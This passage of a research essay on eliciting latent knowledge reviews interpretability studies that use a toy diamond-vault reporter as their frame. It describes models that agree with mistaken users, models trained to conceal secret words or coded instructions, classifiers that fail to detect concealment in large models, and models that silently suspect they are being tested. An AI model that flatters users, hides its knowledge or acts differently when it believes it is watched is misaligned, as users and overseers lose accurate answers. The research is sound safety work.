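To find out how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off again shows which interventions depended on them. In one task, the model has to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual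 neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes on this task came mainly through planted pathways. The search selects for directions that give the right output, regardless of how they produce it.

The planted pathways were built to have strong effects, so these figures don't show how often real networks contain anything similar. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real variable from the search.

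Rejecting edited activations that lie far from natural ones failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that came through planted pathways. Liu and Chen's detector instead confines each neuron in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 1 when individual neurons left their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the activity onto nearby natural patterns helped in some cases, but Liu and Chen regard detecting this kind of pathway as an open problem.

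Two other recent experiments use careful controls. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares each intervention with a push of the same length in a random direction, which had much less effect. It also counts side effects, which are questions about a third concept that the model answered correctly before the intervention and wrongly after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main method scored 0.56 for the intended change, with side effects on 21 per cent of such questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces a model's stated confidence to one position in the text. Interventions there and at the next position disturbed the activations by similar amounts but had markedly different effects on the stated confidence, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result.

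These findings are another reason to test the vault case with a tampered camera. When C = 1, setting D to 0 while holding S at 1 creates a sound camera showing a diamond that isn't there, which no real scene contains. When C = 0, the same change produces a hidden theft, a state the predictor could reach by itself. The investigator's edited activations may still differ from those of a real hidden theft. To check, she would need recordings of the predictor during real hidden thefts, and she may have very few that she can identify.

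## Evidence that language models keep facts and people's beliefs apart

An investigator can test a reporter by intervening only if the network has one state for a fact and another for what someone believes about it. The toy vault is built with both. Most of the evidence on whether trained networks have both comes from language models and from small networks trained on sequences, such as the moves of a game.

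### What counts as a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) split a network into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns an observation α(w) of the world w into activations, and the second turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can read a simplified description φ(w) of the world from them:

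g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

"Simple" usually means linear here, so the definition so far requires little more than a successful probe. Li and colleagues therefore add further conditions. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could extract the same description from the network's input. It is emergent if no simple function could extract that description from the output. It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it.

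The condition about the output matters in the vault. In ordinary scenes, the forecast picture S equals D, so anyone can read D from the output, and the predictor's state for the diamond isn't emergent. Across all four scenes, S can't determine D. We therefore need tampered scenes even to show that the predictor has a non-trivial model of the diamond.

These conditions don't separate facts from states of mind. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the review was positive. When the researchers who found it fixed the neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, the network wrote positive ones. This neuron models a part of the world, the writer's opinion.

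Two older findings started much of the debate about whether language models represent facts. In 2022, Li and others trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that a fairly simple function could read the board position from its activations. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models linearly represent where places are and when things happened. Li and colleagues are cautious about the second finding, because counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of geography. They also note that the Othello network relies partly on brittle rules of thumb.

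### Good predictions without the expected variables

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for world models by giving trained networks new tasks. They fine-tuned each network on many small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the true state, such as the Othello position, and looked at how it extrapolated. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer to input x, the two measures are

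respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ have the same state ),

distinguishing state = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | x and x′ have different states ).

The probabilities are taken over pairs of inputs and over the datasets. A network that had learned Othello positions should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often different answers for games that reach different positions.

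About 90 per cent of the networks' top choices in Othello were legal moves. But after training on 20 million games, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A copy that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello made four other architectures better at respecting state but worse at distinguishing it.

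The networks tended to err by treating two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the right set of legal moves.

This is a bad sign for reporters, because training a reporter means giving the predictor a new task with a limited number of labelled examples. In the vault, harmless tampering (D = 1, C = 0) and a hidden theft (D = 0, C = 0) lead to the same next picture. A reporter that treats them alike gives the human simulator's answers. However, the experiment measures how a network generalises after fine-tuning, so the activations might still contain the state even if fine-tuning didn't make use of it.

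Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces for our solar system, but its predictions were poor. When they fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law.

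In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, gave the network continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training. They then varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse. The network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, made better long-range predictions.

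Good forecasts of an orbit therefore don't show whether a network computes forces or ellipses. The force result warrants some caution because Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not change the variables to see whether the predictions changed. The force is also roughly proportional to the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. A network that predicts the next position from the last two has nearly computed the force already, so this variable may be fairly close to the input and output.

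### How a model works out what a character believes

Earlier probing studies, such as Zhu and colleagues (2024), found that linear probes could read different characters' beliefs from a language model's activations. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model answers questions about such beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 95 per cent of these questions right. The researchers ran their interventions on 80 examples it had answered correctly.

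Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model goes through these steps:

1. At the words for the characters and objects, it forms markers for their order in the story. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object (layers 20 to 34).
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the markers for Bob and the bottle, along with a marker for beer as the first drink (layers 33 to 38).
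3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their markers reach the last position in the text. The model matches them with the copies stored at "beer" and retrieves the marker "first drink".
4. The last position carries this marker from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It works like matching a shelf number in a library and then fetching the book.

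The evidence for the last step is especially good. The experimenters copied the activations at the last position from a story whose answer was "tea", its first drink, into a story whose answer was "coffee", its second drink. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was the first drink in the "coffee" story but the correct answer to neither question. At those layers, the model must be representing the drink's place in the order and not the word itself.

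Other stories add a sentence about whether one character can observe the other. The model forms a marker for this sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about the observed character. When the experimenters replaced the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct appear to use the same mechanism.

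In these stories, though, nobody has a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no idea, and the model is never asked what it really holds. The model records each event once, together with who was involved, and works out Bob's belief from that record when the question comes. It doesn't seem to keep a second version of the world for him. This is closer to the toy formula B = 1 − C(1 − D), where the predictor computes a belief from the states of the diamond and the camera, than to a predictor with separate layouts for the vault and for the guard's opinion of it. The marker for who can see whom plays much the same role as the camera's state.

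An investigator might therefore find no state for "what Bob believes" until somebody asks the model about it. She could still run a useful test by changing the marker for whether Bob can see Carla. The model's answer about what the cup really contains should stay the same, while its answer about what Bob believes should change. Prakash and colleagues tested only the answer about Bob's belief.

Preliminary evidence about false beliefs comes from BigToM, an existing collection of more natural stories. Swapping activations between a story in which a character had seen a change and one in which the character had missed it made Llama-3-70B-Instruct switch to the other possible answer. But the markers occupied different parts of the activation space than in the simpler stories, so a probe or intervention developed on one set may not work on the other. With three characters instead of two, none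 of the three models consistently solved the stories about who could see whom.

### Answers that follow the user

A user can also give a model a belief. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a calculation that is too hard for it when the user suggests an answer. According to a reader's comment on Anthropic's post about the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude settles on the final number and then finds steps that lead to it. If the task is to multiply an unknown cosine by 5 and the user got 4, the model can write 0.8 for the cosine, because 5 × 0.8 = 4.

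The answer depends on the user's belief, as a human simulator's would. But the model read that belief in the prompt, whereas a simulator has to infer a belief that nobody has stated. The model also had no correct value to report, so this case resembles a question about a fact that the predictor never represented. Cases where a model follows the user on questions it can answer are stronger evidence of human simulation.

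Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming one of the three wrong options. The models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. A model picking at random from the four options would agree 25 per cent of the time.

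Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points for any given model. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence about the answer, they should have agreed with experts more often. The pronoun mattered more than expertise, as models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6 per cent on average. There is no obvious reason why the pronoun would affect a simulator of what some particular human thinks, so this looks more like deference to the user.

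To see when the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to earlier layers to show which word it favours so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the runs with and without an opinion began to diverge around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favour the correct answer when no opinion was given, but never developed a strong preference for it when one was. Swapping activations between the two kinds of run changed how often the model agreed with the user. In Llama, however, the swap was at layer 32, the last one, where the model has practically chosen its answer, so the result is weak evidence of where the opinion took effect.

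The logit lens shows only which answer a layer favours, so these results don't establish that the user's opinion stops the model from working out the correct answer. That answer could be present in a form that the lens doesn't pick up. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do register the user's mistake. The study covered twelve open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and examined their attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67 per cent.

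In Gemma-2-2B, the rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads. When Pandey switched off the shared heads, the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. So the heads help the model resist mistaken users, but it judges isolated statements about as well without them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, which means little because guessing on true-or-false questions would give the same result.

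Training a model not to agree with mistaken users may leave the signal in place. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agrees with mistaken users 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the older model. The two rankings of heads still overlap by 71 per cent, down from 79 per cent. Removing the direction associated with users' mistakes from the activations raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one.

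These models resemble the mixed reporter that answers wD + (1 − w)H, where D is the fact and H is the human's belief. Switching off Gemma's shared heads acts like lowering w, the weight on the fact. But Pandey's title claims more than the comparison of heads alone can establish. The comparison averages over all prompts, whether or not the model gave in to the user, so the signal could be weaker on the prompts where it did.

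Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about popular opinion also applies, because on trivia questions a signal for "this is false" would look the same as one for "most people who know about this would disagree". The experiments show that a model can keep the user's opinion apart from a more accurate representation, but that representation could be of what better-informed people believe instead of the facts.

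A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of how it reached an answer either. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict that it would argue its way to the hinted answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they start to reason in writing. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction at that point changed the answer in more than half of cases.

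### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

Researchers can also train a model to keep information it has out of its answers. In an early example from 2023, they trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. These models come closer to a human simulator than a model that agrees with its user does, because they have to work out Bob's answer instead of copying it from the prompt. But the researchers knew both the truth and Bob's rule, so they had labels for the cases where the two differed, which nobody has for a hidden theft.

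In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in its prompt or its training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The researchers tried to recover the 20 secret words by questioning the models and by looking at their activations in layer 32. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

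| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word directly | 0% |
| Start the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three rounds of play | 70% |
| Have another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

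A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Both interpretability methods found information that direct questions never revealed, but another model could do better from the hints alone. This makes the game an easy case, because the secret shapes everything the model says, whereas a theft behind a tampered camera may leave no trace in the footage until someone repairs the camera.

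A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two harder secrets. One model tailors its advice to whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing which. Another, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows a coded instruction that it won't reveal. The most effective methods again worked through the model's text, by starting its reply for it or getting it to write the user's next message. Methods based on the model's activations beat simple baselines but did less well than the text-based ones.

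Concealment may be harder to detect in larger models. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect when a model is hiding what it knows. The classifiers beat human evaluators on smaller models, but they didn't transfer reliably to new architectures or topics, and they did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion parameters. This is compatible with Pandey's results on models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, because a model can contain a signal that a statement is false without a recognisable sign of concealment.

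In the vault case, a detector of concealment would have limited use even if it worked on the largest models. A human simulator doesn't have to suppress the predictor's state for the diamond, because its answer depends on that state only through what a human would see.

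## Reporters trained to put a model's activations into words

The SmartVault's reporter was a thought experiment in 2021, but researchers now build very similar systems. They copy activations out of one language model and train another to answer questions about them in plain English. The first model is the predictor, which forecasts text instead of camera footage. The second is the reporter, which usually starts as a copy of the predictor.

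Some earlier methods, such as Patchscopes, insert an activation into a copy of the model, with no extra training for the task, and read what it writes next. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained the copy as a reporter that answers questions about a model's latent, or internal, states, a task they called LatentQA. They used invented conversations in which an assistant was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The reporter received activations from the conversation and had to answer questions about the assistant, such as what its tone was. The correct answers came from the assistant's instructions.

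### Where the inputs and the correct answers come from

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters on a much wider range of questions. The prompt for one of these reporters contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the reporter's second layer, the program adds each of the predictor's activations to the reporter's own activation at the matching placeholder:

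h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Here h is the reporter's activation, v is the predictor's, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the reporter receives v's direction but not its original length. If the predictor encoded a fact only in that length, this reporter could not read it.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Example | Source of the correct answer |
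|---|---|---|
| Questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions |
| Yes-or-no classification | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predicting nearby text | Which words came just before this? | The text itself |

These answers all come from text or from people's labels for it, not from an independent record of what the predictor knows. A reporter could therefore do well on many of the questions by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any good reader would. Researchers call this text inversion.

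Karvonen and colleagues also tested their reporters on models with hidden information, most of which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The reporters matched or beat the best other methods on three of four tasks, but they were still often wrong. On the models trained to hint at a secret word, the reporter named the word only 21 per cent of the time.

### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such reporters reveal anything that the predictor's input doesn't. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and a reporter trained on the LatentQA data, using 8-billion-parameter models.

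In the first control, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. For Llama 3.1, the text-only model and the trained reporter both averaged 64 per cent, while Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. For Ministral, the text-only model outscored both. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a reporter reads information in the predictor's activations.

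The second control tested whether text inversion was feasible. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then passed the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This two-step method scored at least as high as the trained reporter on four of the six kinds of fact. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for the reporter to work by inversion, though this doesn't show that it does.

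For the third control, the researchers gave the predictor knowledge that the reporter lacked. They invented people, each with a country of origin and favourites such as a food and a sport, and trained the predictor on their biographies. In one version, the facts fitted what one might guess from a person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they made up fantasy names and answers. The trained reporter identified the country in 72 per cent of cases in the first version, 3 per cent in the second and none in the third. With the shuffled facts, the reporter's answers matched the original, guessable facts better than the ones the predictor had learned.

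Li and colleagues then trained a reporter on a larger set of fantasy biographies. Averaged over the six attributes, it was right 24 per cent of the time when it read a predictor that had learned those biographies, and 27 per cent of the time when it read one that had never seen them. Li and colleagues say that a faithful reporter should have scored zero on the second predictor. That standard is a little strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and blind guesses would sometimes be right. But the reporter's score should still have fallen when the predictor lacked the knowledge, and it did not fall.

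A linear probe trained on the first predictor's activations averaged only 25 per cent, so there may have been little for any reporter to read. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own reporters, with somewhat better results. The predictor saw only a sentence giving the person's name. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training set, and a reporter for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Since the facts no longer fitted the names, this is some evidence that the reporters read the predictor's knowledge. However, they were still wrong in most cases, and they had not been trained to say when they were unsure.

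### Reading one's own activations

A copy of the predictor is an attractive choice for the reporter because it already computes with similar activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Belinda Li and others, who found that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. Their training included questions about the effects of swapping activations. Researchers can measure these effects directly, so the correct answers don't depend on what anyone believes about the text.

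Millicent Li's group found a large gap of a similar kind with LatentQA. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79 per cent for a Llama reporter. Part of the gap may arise because it is hard to learn how another model encodes information. They say the wider evidence on whether models can introspect is mixed.

A copy also has the advantage of having learned the same facts as the predictor, so its answers tend to match what the predictor has learned even when it guesses instead of reading the activations. Better answers from a copy are therefore weak evidence that it reads the activations better. The comparison is more informative when the reporter and the predictor have learned different things, as with the invented people.

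### Guessing from context and simulating a human

A reporter that guesses from context can differ from a human simulator, because it answers with its own best inference from the text or footage rather than the inference a human would make. Suppose a plan for the vault uses a camera fault that the labeller has never heard of. A reporter that knows about the fault may guess that the diamond is gone, but a simulator of the labeller will say that it is present.

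Here x is what the predictor was given and k is what it concluded about the diamond. The direct translator reports k, the guesser reports its guess g(x), and the simulator reports the human's belief b(x). If an investigator changes k but leaves the predictor's record of x alone, the translator's answer changes while g(x) and b(x) stay the same. This distinguishes the translator from both other reporters. Scrambling all the activations would not, because the guesser and the simulator also get x from the activations and would start giving nonsense answers too.

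The experiments with invented people are a version of this test. They keep the name in the prompt fixed and use training to change the information stored in the predictor, so nobody has to find the state for k. The results look most like a mixture of reading and guessing, in which guessing plays a large part.

Passing such a test would not show that a report is direct, because a predictor's model of what a guard thinks is also privileged information if the predictor never states it. A second-hand simulator that answered from this model would pass and still be wrong about a theft hidden from the guard. The test could catch this simulator only if the invented biographies included mistaken beliefs, such as a neighbour's wrong belief about someone's favourite food.

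Training can also push a reporter towards both shortcuts at once. Training it to predict nearby text rewards it for recovering x, and training it to answer questions such as "Is this statement true?" rewards it for agreeing with the people who labelled the statements.

### Training questions that are harder to guess

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce the reward for guessing. They had another language model split the predictor's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but such that it might be answerable from the activations. The correct answer comes from what the predictor wrote next.

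This is a better source of answers than an outside opinion of the text. But it rewards the reporter for predicting the predictor's output, which may differ from what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor's output agrees with a user's mistake, the reporter learns to predict that agreement.

On a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built for such reporters, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading five adjacent layers at once, training on the predictor's own writing, and adding the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. They still describe the capability gains as marginal and say the main improvement is that the answers are more usable. Reporters they trained further on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

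One of their comparisons, on why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, does include a text-only control. An original Activation Oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when it read the last 50 positions, better than the model itself scored with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 when it read only the final position.

Made-up details remain common. On the secret-word task, a reporter reading a single position was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers took ten answers to each question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, they kept 19.4 per cent of the cases, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. This filter helps with errors that vary between attempts, but a human simulator would pass it easily, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

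### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average, they measure success by

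1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

The reconstruction score is 0 if the second model does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

ARC objected to a similar reward because a reporter could hide information in its wording, and that objection applies here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require a description to be readable or to mean what the activation represents. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries of the input text, and by penalising the describing model for drifting too far. Starting from summaries may also encourage that model to describe the text.

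The researchers tested whether the descriptions are causally connected to the predictor's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, this steered the model away from its original rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

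This is good evidence that the rebuilt direction affects the model's plan. It doesn't show that the describing model read the plan, because anyone could guess "rabbit" from a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it". Testing the describing model would mean changing the plan in the activation and checking whether the description changed to match.

Another case is harder to explain as guessing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

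They also used the descriptions to look for cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify these suspicions. But a reporter that reconstructed the transcript and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern. The descriptions also contain verifiably false details, though usually on the right theme. For example, one might name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty.

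A simpler readout has less scope for this kind of invention. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into words for the concepts a model is using. They report, in what they present as preliminary work, that it finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. A linear map can't simulate a human or reason its way to a guess, but it could still pick up the predictor's own model of a human. The lens also doesn't answer questions.

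### Direct reporting through training alone

Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is meant to improve a model's answers without looking inside the model. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will reward the answer, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, which determined the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Suggestibility ranged from 33 to 100 per cent in training and was zero in the final test. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the descriptions, though three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour.

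In this experiment, correcting the user was rewarded more than agreeing when suggestibility was below about 67 per cent, so training included many cases that rewarded the truth over the user's belief. The vault is harder because nobody can supply such cases for hidden thefts. A reporter told to satisfy an evaluator who knows everything might check the predictor's state to find out whether the diamond is there, or it might simulate an unusually careful human. Harris and colleagues worry that a model may interpret the description of this evaluator based on the real ones it has encountered.

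### Translation without the mechanism

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that describe activations in words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms, and now favours work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

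Anthropic made this change partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes a readable account of the activations more valuable, but it also leaves less text to check that account against.

A structural test of a reporter needs to identify only the predictor's states that track one fact and how the reporter's answer depends on them, rather than explain the whole predictor. A fluent translation of the activations shows neither the states nor the dependence, because a reporter can produce a correct description by guessing. The reporter is also a language model about as large as the predictor, so its workings are no easier to trace. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their method as a black box that answers questions without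 exposing its reasoning.

These systems make one experiment easier, because the activations pass from the predictor to the reporter at a known point. An investigator can edit the reporter's copies after the predictor has finished with them. In an ordinary vault scene, she could change the state for the diamond to "gone" in every layer that the reporter reads. The predictor could not recompute its states for the screen or for what a human will believe. A direct translator would then answer "gone", while a context guesser, a human simulator and a second-hand simulator would still answer "present".

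Like any intervention, the edit could disturb other states or make the reporter behave abnormally. A reporter's description may suggest where to look for the diamond's state, but because the researcher is testing the reporter, evidence that the predictor relies on that state has to come from the predictor's own forecasts.
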